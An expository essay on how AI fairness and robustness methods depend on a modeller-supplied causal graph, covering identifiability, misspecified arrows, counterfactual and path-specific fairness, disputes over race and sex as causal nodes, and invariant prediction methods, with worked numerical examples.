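# Who supplies the causal graph when AI safety methods assume one

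## What a causal graph claims and why data alone cannot supply it

A causal graph is a diagram in which the nodes are variables and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. In the standard form, following the arrows never leads back to the starting node, so much of the literature calls these diagrams directed acyclic graphs, or DAGs. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) traces the idea to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who combined equations with arrow diagrams in the 1920s. Epidemiologists now use causal graphs to work out from medical records what a treatment would do. Researchers also use them to try to make AI systems fair, robust, interpretable or safe, for instance by checking whether a lending model would have treated an applicant differently if the applicant had been of another race.

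AI safety methods that assume a causal graph tend to give conditional results: if the graph is correct, this system is fair, or this agent has no incentive to deceive. The modeller, which may be a person, a team or a program, supplies the graph by choosing its variables and arrows. If the graph is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the actual system, and the modeller cannot work out the right graph from the data alone.

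### Reading a graph

Textor (2015), in *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty*, the manual for a program that analyses causal graphs, uses two small examples about smoking. Joined together they make a graph with four nodes:

matches ← smoking → tar → cancer

Smoking leads people to carry matches. It also leaves tar in the lungs, and the tar can cause cancer. Smoking is a *parent* of tar because an arrow runs directly from smoking to tar, and cancer is a *descendant* of smoking because following the arrows from smoking leads to cancer. Tar is a *mediator* because it lies on the route by which smoking affects cancer. Smoking is a *confounder* of matches and cancer, a common cause that makes the two correlate even though neither influences the other. A survey would probably find more lung cancer among people who carry matches. If the graph is right, the correlation disappears once the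 analyst compares smokers only with smokers and non-smokers only with non-smokers.

A *collider* is a node with two arrows pointing into it. Holding a collider fixed creates a misleading correlation, the opposite of what happens with a confounder. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and a third variable records whether at least one shows tails. The coins are independent, but among the tosses with at least one tail, if the first coin shows heads, the second must show tails.

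Whether one variable causes another "directly" depends on which variables are in the diagram. Without tar in the example, the arrow would run straight from smoking to cancer, though the biology would be the same. According to *Can large language models build causal graphs?* (2023), a causal graph must also include every common cause of any pair of its variables, whether or not that cause has been measured.

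Drawing an arrow in a causal graph is a weak claim. An arrow from smoking to tar means that smoking may affect tar, by an amount that the data will settle and that could be zero. Leaving an arrow out is the strong claim, as Textor tells DAGitty's users, because it rules the influence out. Pearl counts the assumptions in a chain Z → X → Y. The modeller draws two arrows and makes seven assumptions, four by leaving out the other possible arrows and three by assuming that each pair of variables has no hidden common cause. Observational data cannot test any of the seven alone, but can test what they imply together, that Z and Y should be unrelated among cases with the same value of X.

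A causal graph doesn't specify how strong each influence is or what form it takes. A *structural causal model* adds this information with an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its parents and a noise term representing everything the modeller left out. Each equation describes influence in one direction only, which the graph's arrows record. If the severity x of a disease determines the severity y of a symptom through y = βx + u, we can rearrange the equation as x = (y − u)/β, but that doesn't mean relieving the symptom cures the disease.

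An *intervention* sets a variable to a value from outside, written do(X = x). *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines it as replacing the model's equation for X with the constant x and leaving every other equation unchanged. If the police confiscate everyone's matches, the arrow from smoking to matches disappears, people smoke as before, and cancer rates stay the same. *Observing* that someone carries no matches, by contrast, is evidence that the person does not smoke.

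### Three graphs for one dataset

Suppose a survey records whether each person exercises (X = 1) and whether each person is in good health (Y = 1). Half the population exercises, so P(X = 1) = 0.5. Good health is more common among people who exercise, with P(Y = 1 given X = 1) = 0.8, than among those who don't, with P(Y = 1 given X = 0) = 0.2. A health ministry wants to know what share of people would be in good health if everyone exercised, which is P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)). At least three causal models fit the survey data.

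| Causal graph | Equations | P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y | X is a fair coin; Y copies X, with a 0.2 chance of flipping | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Y → X | Y is a fair coin; X copies Y, with a 0.2 chance of flipping | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| X ← U → Y, with U hidden | U is a fair coin; X copies U; Y copies U, with a 0.2 chance of flipping | 0.8 | 0.5 |

All three models produce the same four frequencies: 40 per cent of people exercise and are healthy, 40 per cent are neither, and each of the two mixed groups makes up 10 per cent. In the first model, forcing X to 1 leaves the equation for Y in place, so Y equals 1 unless the noise flips it, and the healthy share rises to 80 per cent. In the second, good health makes people exercise, so overwriting the equation for X does not affect Y, and the healthy share stays at 50 per cent. In the third, a hidden common cause such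 as income affects both variables, and the healthy share again stays at 50 per cent. The programme would therefore raise the healthy share by thirty percentage points or not at all, and the ministry could not find out which by repeating the survey on ten times as many people.

It is also possible that exercise affects health while income affects both exercise and health. In that case, the survey only narrows the answer to between 0.4 and 0.9. The half of the population that already exercises contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The other half could contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, because nobody has seen them exercise. Since the present rate is 0.5, the survey data are not enough to tell whether the programme would help or harm.

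Pearl points out that a causal assumption keeps its full influence on the answer at any sample size, whereas a Bayesian's prior guess about a parameter matters less as the sample grows. Pearl calls a question *identifiable* if the data can settle it under a given set of assumptions, meaning that any two models that satisfy those assumptions and agree on the data must also agree on the answer. The three models in the table agree on the data but not on the answer, so the ministry's question is not identifiable without assumptions about the arrows. If the ministry may assume that health does not influence exercise and that nothing influences both, the question becomes identifiable, and the answer is the 0.8 in the survey.

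The philosopher Nancy Cartwright (1979) argued that causal laws do not reduce to laws of probability. A cause should make its effect more frequent, but a correlation with another cause can hide the increase. The second chapter of *Nature's capacities and their measurement* (Cartwright, 1989) is titled "No Causes In, No Causes Out". Pearl quotes this slogan on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2018) to support the claim that no causal question can be answered from data alone.

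Deaton and Cartwright (2018) hold in *Reflections on RCTs* that the principle applies to randomised trials too. If a coin toss decides who exercises, neither health nor income can influence X, and the trial can distinguish the first model in the table from the other two. But the conclusion still needs the premise that the treatment is unrelated to every other cause of the outcome. The toss alone does not secure this, because participants may learn which group they are in, or drop out of one group more than the other. Their view seems right, though it is compatible with thinking that trials are special. The experimenter has made part of the graph true by cutting the arrows into X, which is a better reason to leave them out than a modeller's opinion that they were never there.

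### Equivalence classes

With three variables the data have a little more to offer. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) compares the four ways of directing the arrows when B sits between A and C:

- the chain A → B → C
- the same chain reversed, A ← B ← C
- the fork A ← B → C
- the collider A → B ← C

In both chains and in the fork, A and C are generally correlated, and the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. In the collider, A and C are unrelated, but holding B fixed can make them correlate, as with the coins. Independence tests on observational data can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but not those three from one another. The three form an *equivalence class*, a set of causal graphs that imply the same independences. Two graphs belong to the same class if they join the same pairs of variables and have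 the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two parents are not joined by an arrow.

Graphs in the same class can imply completely different effects for the same action. Forcing A to a new value can change C in the chain that starts at A, but not in the reversed chain or the fork. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not fully determine the effects of interventions. Causal discovery algorithms, which infer graphs from data, are subject to this limit and need causal assumptions of their own.

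*Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* warns that statisticians also use directed graphs purely to summarise which variables are independent of which. The arrows in such a graph don't justify causal conclusions, but the graph looks the same as a causal one, so someone who receives a graph from someone else can't tell from the drawing alone whether its arrows represent causes.

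### Counterfactuals need more than the graph

A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened in the same case if one variable had been different. It is the third of the layers that *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Take a person in the survey who exercises and is healthy, and suppose that the first model in the table is correct. Calculating whether this person would have been healthy without exercise takes three steps, known as abduction, action and prediction.

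1. Infer the noise. Y copies X unless the noise flips it. Here X = 1 and Y = 1, so for this person the noise did not flip.
2. Change the variable. Replace the equation for X with X = 0.
3. Recompute. Y copies X, and the noise, carried over from step 1, still does not flip. So Y = 0.

Under this equation, the person would certainly have been in poor health, but other equations give different answers. Suppose two independent draws settle each person's health, one if they exercise (good with probability 0.8) and one if they do not (good with probability 0.2). The graph is still X → Y, and the survey data and the effect of every intervention are unchanged. Step 1 now reveals only the first draw, so the chance that the person would have been healthy without exercising is 0.2. Across all the equations that fit this graph and these data, that chance can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25.

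A perfect experiment would not narrow that range, because nobody can observe the same person both exercising and not exercising. In Pearl's medical example, equal proportions of patients die with and without a treatment, so the treatment may have done nothing, or it may have killed some patients and saved as many others. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), a counterfactual about an individual has a definite answer only when the model is fully specified, including its mechanisms. A safety or fairness claim about what would have happened to a particular person therefore depends on the modeller's equations as well as the graph's arrows.

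### Ways for a graph to be wrong

*Misspecification* means any difference between the graph that the modeller supplied and the true one. The smoking example can go wrong in five ways:

- A missing arrow. Smoke may harm the lungs by routes other than tar. A modeller who omits the direct arrow from smoking to cancer will conclude that a perfect tar filter makes cigarettes safe.
- An extra arrow, say from matches to cancer. This is usually the cheapest error, since the data can still reveal an effect of zero. The cost is a less precise estimate, or a question that the graph no longer allows anyone to answer.
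- A reversed arrow. People who feel ill may give up smoking, in which case the disease influences the habit. Data from a single moment often hide influences that ran in both directions over time.
- An omitted confounder, such as a gene that disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer.
- Badly chosen variables. "Smoking" may lump together habits with different effects, so that do(smoking = 0) has no single meaning. Deaton and Cartwright raise the same problem for trials, where the label on a treatment may not pick out the feature that does the causal work. Whether a uniquely right set of variables exists at all is a matter of dispute.

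To expose such errors, Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020), in *DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)*, propose mechanically generating alternatives to a graph. They start with an exposure A, an outcome Y and one measured confounder L, which is about the simplest graph an observational study could use. The procedure returns five alternatives: the graph omits a known confounder, it omits an unknown confounder, Y causes A, L is a mediator, or L is a collider. The analyst has to justify dismissing each one.

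In the last two cases, reversing one arrow (for the mediator) or two (for the collider) makes an otherwise sound calculation wrong. If L is a confounder, the analyst should compare cases within each value of L and then average the results, weighting each value by how common it is. If L is a mediator, the same procedure removes whatever part of the effect runs through L. If L is a collider, the procedure creates a spurious effect. Among tosses with at least one tail, for example, tails on the first coin cuts the chance of tails on the second from 1 to one half. Haber and colleagues keep only those rivals that would change how to estimate the effect or how many causal routes lead from A to Y. Some errors are harmless for the question the graph is meant to answer, so a reviewer needs to know that question before judging whether the graph is good enough.

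### Graphs of the world and graphs of a computation

In AI safety, a causal graph may describe the world in which a system acts or the computation inside the system. A graph of the world might include an applicant's schooling, income and repayment record, or a patient's disease and the hospital that took the scan. In a graph of the computation, a node stands for an intermediate quantity that a neural network is supposed to compute, and an arrow means that one quantity feeds into another.

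A causal graph of a neural network can be checked more directly than a causal graph of the world. A lender cannot change an applicant's race or childhood and rerun that person's life, so a graph of the world relies heavily on assumptions that observation cannot test. A researcher with access to a network can run it on an input, then run it again on the same input with part of its internal activity overwritten. This intervenes on a single case while holding everything else fixed, which no clinic can do with a patient. The researcher still has to propose the variables and decide which part of the network's activity represents each one.

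## How fair prediction depends on the arrows

A lender that deletes race from its data often still treats applicants of different races differently, because postcodes, schooling and other records carry information about race. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) proposed a causal criterion, under which a prediction about a person is *counterfactually fair* if it would have been the same had that person's protected attribute, such as race or sex, been different. Researchers still build on this definition. For example, *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends it from single predictions to sets of likely answers.

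In the formal version, A is the protected attribute, X is everything else on record about the person, U stands for background factors that nobody has recorded, and Ŷ is the prediction. Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a and y, and every other value a′ that A could take,

P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y given X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y given X = x, A = a)

Here A ← a means an intervention that sets A to a. Both sides concern the same person, so the analyst infers U from that person's records and keeps that inference when changing A. Kusner and colleagues chose this over the simpler requirement that changing A make no difference on average, because a policy that discriminated against half the population and in favour of the other half could still meet that requirement.

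Any predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is counterfactually fair, because changing A cannot affect those variables. They may be recorded variables or noise terms that the modeller works out from the equations.

Suppose an insurer wants to predict drivers' accidents, Y, from their taste for red cars, X. Aggressive driving, U, causes accidents and also draws people to red cars. Drivers of one race like red cars more but have no more accidents than anyone else. In the simplest version, with race as A, X = A + U and Y = U. An insurer that prices on X alone will overcharge drivers of that race. An insurer that uses both X and A can compute X − A, which equals U, and its prediction is counterfactually fair. But if race also affects the outcome through discrimination, the true graph has an arrow from A to Y. A regression on X and A then passes that effect on to the prediction, which is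 no longer fair.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and an entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influence both, so they could not use any recorded variable directly. One of their models assumed a hidden variable, "knowledge", influencing all the scores. Another treated each score as a fixed contribution from race and sex plus a noise term, and used the noise terms to predict grades. The average error was 0.873 for a model that used every variable, 0.929 for the hidden-knowledge model and 0.918 for the noise-term model. If the graph is right, fairness required only a modest loss of accuracy. To check whether ordinary predictors were unfair, the researchers assumed that their own hidden-knowledge graph was true and used it to generate the counterfactual students.

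### A missing arrow

Suppose A is 0 or 1, X1 = A + e1 is a test score, and X2 = A + e2 is an index of the applicant's neighbourhood. The modeller draws the arrow from A to X1 but leaves out the arrow from A to X2. Under the recipe, the noise term e1 = X1 − A is safe to use, and X2 seems safe too, so the modeller builds the predictor (X1 − A) + X2 and certifies it as fair. One applicant has A = 0, X1 = 2 and X2 = 3.

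| | X1 | X2 | (X1 − A) + X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded, A = 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| A set to 1, modeller's graph | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| A set to 1, true graph | 3 | 4 | 6 |

In the true model, the predictor equals e1 + e2 + A, so changing A from 0 to 1 raises every applicant's prediction by 1. The proof of fairness is valid, but it assumes that race does not influence where people live.

The graph implies that A and X2 are unrelated, but the data would show a correlation, which a careful modeller might notice. The modeller could still attribute the correlation to a common cause and leave the arrow out. Published graphs differ on this point. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, propose the Standard Fairness Model, a template that sorts variables into the protected attribute, the outcome, mediators that the attribute may influence, and confounders that it does not influence.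 They give postcode as an example of a confounder. Kusner and colleagues, in an example about policing, make neighbourhood a descendant of race because of historically segregated housing. A predictor that uses postcode is therefore acceptable under one graph and unfair under the other. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, likewise gives two graphs that generate the same data but lead to different judgements about fairness.

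*Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes two similar errors. In its true model, race influences education, education influences salary, and salary influences what car a person buys. The task is to predict salary.

- If the modeller reverses the last arrow, so that the car influences the salary, the car no longer descends from race. The recipe then allows it as an input, and it brings the influence of race with it.
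- If the modeller misses the arrow from race to education, education looks safe. A predictor that simply equals the education score then moves by 1 when race changes, as in the table above. Ma and colleagues suggest that this could easily happen when a minority makes up only 10 per cent of the data.

Some methods penalise unfairness during training, and a wrong graph makes them miscalculate the penalty. Suppose a linear predictor has weights w1 on education, w2 on the car and wS on race. In the true model, a one-unit change in race changes the prediction by w1 + w2 + wS. Under the reversed arrow, the modeller calculates the change as w1 + wS, so training can reduce the penalty to zero while w2 stays as large as is needed for accurate predictions.

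Ma and colleagues respond with a method that doesn't need a supplied graph, though they accept that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any causal model. Their method assumes that nothing influences the protected attribute and that the direct causes of the target predict it in the same way in every group. The second assumption fails if employers pay equally educated people differently based on race, a problem that a fairness method should be able to handle.

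### Labelling the paths

Counterfactual fairness blocks every path from the protected attribute to the decision, but a modeller may think some of those paths are legitimate. *Path-specific fairness* requires the modeller to label each path through the graph as fair or unfair. The decision must then stay the same, on average, when the attribute changes only along the unfair paths.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, illustrate this with a college that sees each applicant's race and test score. Race affects educational opportunities, and opportunities affect the score in two ways: by making students better prepared, and directly, for example through coaching for the test. Suppose the college accepts the influence of preparation but objects to the influence of coaching. To test a policy, the analyst computes an applicant's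 preparation from the opportunities the applicant really had, then recomputes the score using that preparation and the opportunities of the other race. The admission decision takes the new score and the applicant's actual race. If Π is the set of unfair paths and W is the information used to group similar applicants, the requirement is

E[D(Π, a′) given W] = E[D given W]

where D is the decision and D(Π, a′) is the decision after changing A to a′ along the paths in Π. If Π contains every path and W contains everything on record, this is counterfactual fairness again.

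The labels alone can decide the verdict. In a hypothetical university with two departments, department 1 admits 60 per cent of its applicants and department 2 admits 20 per cent, and neither treats men and women differently. Eighty per cent of the men apply to department 1, compared with 20 per cent of the women.

- Men's admission rate: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52 per cent
- Women's admission rate: 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28 per cent

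In a simple additive model of admissions, Plečko and Bareinboim show that the gender gap in admission rates equals the direct effect of gender plus the difference between genders in application patterns times the difference between departments in admission rates. Here that is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percentage points, all of it through the choice of department. All 24 points count as discrimination if the path from gender through department to admission is unfair, and none do if it is fair. The graph, equations and data are the same either way, so more applicants or a better experiment would not settle the question.

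The example simplifies a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished when each department was examined separately. Kusner and colleagues judge the path through department choice acceptable if applicants controlled that choice. Someone who thinks that schools steered girls away from mathematics would label it unfair. A modeller could add a node for advice at school and label the new paths separately, but people could dispute those labels too. The arrow from department to admission is also questionable, since a university has some control over how many places each department offers.

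American discrimination law is one source of labels for which paths are permitted. An employer may use a criterion that disadvantages a protected group if the criterion is a "business necessity", and Plečko and Bareinboim translate this into a list of permitted paths. Their *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) argues that two apparently incompatible fairness criteria, equal rates of favourable decisions across groups and predictions that mean the same thing for every group, lie at opposite ends of a range set by that list. *Mind the Gap* (2024) divides necessity into weak and strong forms, which differ in how much disparity a decision rule may add to the disparity already in the outcome. These distinctions help state a policy precisely, but a court, regulator or employer still has to decide what is necessary.

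Even an effect labelled "direct" can have an unexpected source. In *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025) applied the Standard Fairness Model to more than a million intensive-care patients in Australia and almost 39,000 at a hospital in Boston. They drew the graph from domain knowledge and split the difference in death rates between majority and minority patients into three parts. Positive numbers mean a higher death rate among majority patients.

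| | Confounded | Indirect | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, non-Indigenous minus Indigenous | 1.8 | −2.7 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Boston, white minus African-American | 1.1 | −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

*Figures are percentage points.*

The direct effect seems to show that intensive care favours minority patients. The researchers think a more likely explanation is that people with poor access to primary care end up in intensive care with less severe conditions, which makes their survival look better. Indigenous Australians were 182 per cent more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason, and the direct effect tended to be stronger in the groups where their excess risk of admission was higher. If this explanation is right, the direct arrow reflects a selection process that the graph leaves out. An effect in the opposite direction could have been just as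 misleading, and readers might have been quicker to accept it as discrimination.

The same study treats socioeconomic status as a confounder in the Australian data, on the grounds that ethnicity does not necessarily influence it. A modeller who thinks that being Indigenous affects a person's income or where they can live would treat socioeconomic status as a mediator, and its contribution would then count as indirect instead of confounded.

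### Race and sex as single nodes

So far the disputes have been about which arrows to draw and how to label them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to the node for sex itself. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that each arrow represents a separate mechanism that could be changed without changing the others. Calculating a direct effect of sex on admission relies on this assumption, because the analyst changes sex while holding the choice of department fixed.

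Their main analogy is religion. A graph might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility. By modularity, we could remove all these effects and "Catholic" would still mean what it does today. But these practices and beliefs are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so they are related to it *constitutively*, as hydrogen and oxygen atoms are to a water molecule. An individual Catholic can still skip Mass on this view, but the problem is using such individuals to estimate what the category causes when separated from its practices.

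Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that sex works in a similar way. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of the social meaning of sex and helps explain why sex discrimination is a special kind of wrong. A committee that rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, but nobody worries about earlobe discrimination, because people's lives are not organised around earlobes. If the direct effect of sex matters only because of the "indirect" ones, separating the two may remove what made the question important. They propose first diagramming what constitutes a social category, then arguing about which treatment of it is unfair.

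Kusner and colleagues anticipated part of this dispute. They call it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes, and they treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many more specific interventions, each of which may be possible alone but which cannot all be carried out together. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such traits can be causes. *Gender disparities in rehospitalisations after coronary artery bypass grafting* (2024) contrasts the statistician Paul Holland's slogan "no causation without manipulation" with Glymour and Glymour's view that race and sex can be causes even if nobody could manipulate them.

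Plečko and Bareinboim defend causal models on legal and practical grounds. US law often requires a plaintiff to show a strong causal connection between a practice and a disparity, and statistics alone cannot distinguish a biased committee from a disparity that arises through department choice. They also want social scientists and policymakers to help build the graph, and their template does not require specifying the arrows among the mediators or among the confounders. These are good reasons to state causal assumptions openly, but they do not answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because the template still represents the protected attribute as a single node, with one arrow to the outcome and another to the mediators.

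Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, answer the objection with the example of a bird trained to peck at red things. Nobody can turn an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a single graph shouldn't show colour as a cause of shade. We can use two graphs, one with shades and one with colours, and a mapping that assigns crimson and scarlet to red. Red causes pecking if any change of shade that turns the object from red to blue has the same effect on the bird. Similarly, race can be a variable in a coarse graph, while names, ancestry, schooling and social position are variables in a detailed one. Changing race then means changing some of those details, and it is no longer a problem that they come as a bundle.

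This works only if different ways of changing race have roughly the same effect. Mossé and colleagues point out that changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a CV, or "Harvard" to "Howard", may each change the race that best matches the CV, but the two changes could affect an employer differently. They consider it an open, largely empirical question whether any plausible mapping passes this test across many settings. They also accept that choosing what goes into the mapping requires moral judgement. Their proposal seems to me the best available answer to the objection that a causal model of race makes no sense, but it means the modeller must also supply the mapping.

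In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a man for being gay, the justices disagreed about what to hold fixed when imagining the employee as a woman. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that counterfactual fairness has no definite content until someone chooses which counterfactual worlds to consider. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) tries to avoid the modularity assumption by using "backtracking" counterfactuals, which keep the model's equations unchanged and trace a different value back to different background conditions.

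Some claims about discrimination can be tested without the contested causal graph. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. This shows that names affected callbacks, and the result doesn't depend on what race is. A lender can similarly change one field and rerun its own model to see whether the prediction changes. But counterfactual fairness also covers everything else that would have been different in the applicant's life, and the lender needs the graph to work that out.

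### When the graph is right

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that causal fairness can produce policies that almost nobody would choose, even when everyone agrees on the graph, the equations and the labels. They consider decision makers who agree on which applicants are worth admitting and how to rank applicants within each racial group, but differ in how much they value diversity. For almost every distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies path-specific fairness is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means that all of these decision makers would prefer another policy with the same limit on places. The result also covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the alternative policy produced more graduates and a more diverse class.

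The theorem requires some technical conditions and covers only the preferences just described. It leaves out the view that a college owes applicants equal treatment for its own sake, even if that means fewer graduates and less diversity. The problem extends beyond causal definitions, since the researchers prove a similar result for a common criterion that compares error rates between groups without any graph.

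Their other main theorem implies that, in the college example, counterfactual fairness forces the college to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of test score. To see why, suppose scores are either high or low, and the highest admission chance is 80 per cent, which goes to high scorers in group 0. If one of these applicants had belonged to group 1, they might have scored high or low, each with some probability. Fairness requires their 80 per cent to equal the average chance across those two possibilities. Since nobody's chance exceeds 80 per cent, high and low scorers in group 1 must both have exactly 80 per cent. A low scorer in group 0 would therefore have had an 80 per cent chance in group 1 whatever their score, so fairness requires that they have 80 per cent too.

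The argument assumes that race influences the test score and that changing an applicant's race could change any score to any other. If the college also records age, and race does not influence age, the college can select by age but still not by score. The theorem does not cover versions of path-specific fairness that group applicants by less than their full record, though Nilforoshan and colleagues find that these versions typically still lead to dominated policies.

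Another exception would arise if belonging to group 1 lowered every applicant's score by exactly 50 points. The college could then rank applicants by score and set the bar 50 points lower for that group. Nilforoshan and colleagues doubt that race affects everyone by the same amount, but Kusner and colleagues assume such a constant shift when they predict law-school grades from noise terms. So even if the arrows stay the same, whether a fair college may rank its applicants or must draw lots can depend on the form of an equation, which generally can't be settled even by experiments.

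## How robust prediction depends on the graph

A model that predicts well on data like its training data often does worse elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier trained to tell cows from camels using photographs in which most cows are in green pastures and most camels are in deserts. The classifier can score well by using the landscape, but then it fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is a *spurious feature*, which means that it correlates with the target without causing it and that the correlation may change in a new setting, or *domain*.

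A causal graph can help show which features will keep predicting a target in a new domain, but the answer depends on which way the arrows run and on what differs between the domains. Data from the old domain can't settle either. Moving to a new domain may change how common a cause is without changing what it does. For example, smoking leaves tar in the lungs in countries with many smokers and in countries with few. In such cases, a predictor built on the direct causes of its target should still work. Some researchers apply similar reasoning to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. There is also a theorem in the other direction, that an agent robust to enough changes must have learned a causal model.

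### Searching for what stays the same

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a search procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. It needs data from several domains, such as ordinary cells and cells in which experimenters have knocked out a gene. In the linear version, the modeller assumes that a single equation holds in every domain:

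Y = μ + γX + ε

Here X is the vector of candidate variables, γ is the vector of their coefficients, and ε is a noise term. The noise must have the same distribution in every domain and be independent of the variables with non-zero coefficients. The direct causes of Y meet this requirement if no intervention acts on Y and no hidden confounder influences Y. The procedure tests every subset of the variables and returns only the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

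This makes the procedure conservative. If the domains are identical, even the empty subset passes, so the procedure returns no variables. If the assumptions hold, any variables it returns are, with high probability, all direct causes of Y. The modeller doesn't have to draw the graph or know which variables the interventions changed, but still has to choose the variables and justify the conditions on Y.

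Arjovsky and colleagues objected that invariant causal prediction presupposes a meaningful graph among the measured variables, which is awkward when the variables are pixels. Their alternative, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction:

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain e

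Rₑ is the average error in domain e. The constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows when a small change to w would reduce the error in any one domain.

To show what the constraint does, Arjovsky and colleagues use the chain X1 → Y → X2. X1 has variance σ², Y equals X1 plus noise of variance σ², and X2 equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training domains have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best linear predictors of Y have these coefficients:

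| Features used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 only | 1 | 1 |
| X2 only | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Both | 0.09 on X1, 0.91 on X2 | 0.05 on X1, 0.95 on X2 |

Only the predictor that uses X1, the cause, is the same in both domains. Ordinary training, which pools the data and minimises the total error, puts nearly all the weight on X2 because X2 predicts Y more accurately. In a new domain where something fixes X2 at a million, the resulting model would make absurd predictions.

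*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proved that in a linear model, IRM finds the right predictor only if there are more training domains than dimensions of unstable features. Images probably have far more such dimensions than there are training domains available. In the non-linear case, a predictor can come close to satisfying IRM's objective and still have almost zero accuracy in a domain where the unstable correlations reverse.

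### Three families of graph

Even with unlimited domains, IRM's objective may be the wrong one. Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, start with a program that screened retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand. Its performance varied between clinics, possibly because of differences in room lighting, camera wear and use of eye drops. None of these causes the disease, but they can correlate with it, for instance if staff leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight.

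In Wang and Veitch's general model, Y is the target, X is the input, and Z is the set of spurious factors, such as lighting, that influence X but not Y. A hidden variable U influences both Y and Z, and only the distribution of U changes between domains. Z affects some aspects of the photograph, such as its brightness, but not others, such as whether a blood vessel is damaged. The unaffected aspects are the *stable part* of X. Wang and Veitch prove that domain shifts of this kind allow exactly three families of causal graph.

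| Family | Arrows | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | Y → stable part | Eye disease damages vessels that show in the photograph | P(stable part given Y) |
| Confounded-outcome | stable part → Y ← U | The text of a product review, and how upbeat its readers are, influence whether they call it helpful | P(stable part) |
| Confounded-descendant | U → stable part → Y | A hospital predicts disease from tests that reflect both its causes and its effects | P(Y given stable part) |

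Researchers have built training methods meant to keep each quantity in the last column fixed. Invariant causal prediction and IRM belong with the confounded-descendant family. Using a method from the wrong family can discard the stable part and may even increase the model's reliance on the spurious factors. A modeller who chooses IRM is therefore assuming a causal graph, even without having to draw it.

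Finding the stable part doesn't always produce a robust predictor. It does in the confounded-descendant family, because the best predictor is the same in every domain. In the anti-causal family, the error can grow only in proportion to the change in label frequencies. In the confounded-outcome family, robustness isn't guaranteed, because U influences Y through a path that may not be detectable from the input. Wang and Veitch also leave open how often real domain shifts fit their model.

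### A symptom in two hospitals

Suppose a disease, Y, causes a symptom, X. The symptom appears in 80 per cent of people with the disease and 20 per cent of people without it, so P(X = 1 given Y = 1) = 0.8 and P(X = 1 given Y = 0) = 0.2. Half the patients at hospital A have the disease, compared with 90 per cent at hospital B. If p is the share of patients with the disease, Bayes' rule gives

P(Y = 1 given X = 1) = 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.2(1 − p))

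At hospital A this is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, and at hospital B it is 0.72/0.74 = 0.97.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| P(X = 1 given Y = 1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(X = 1 given Y = 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| P(X = 1) | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| P(Y = 1 given X = 1) | 0.80 | 0.97 |
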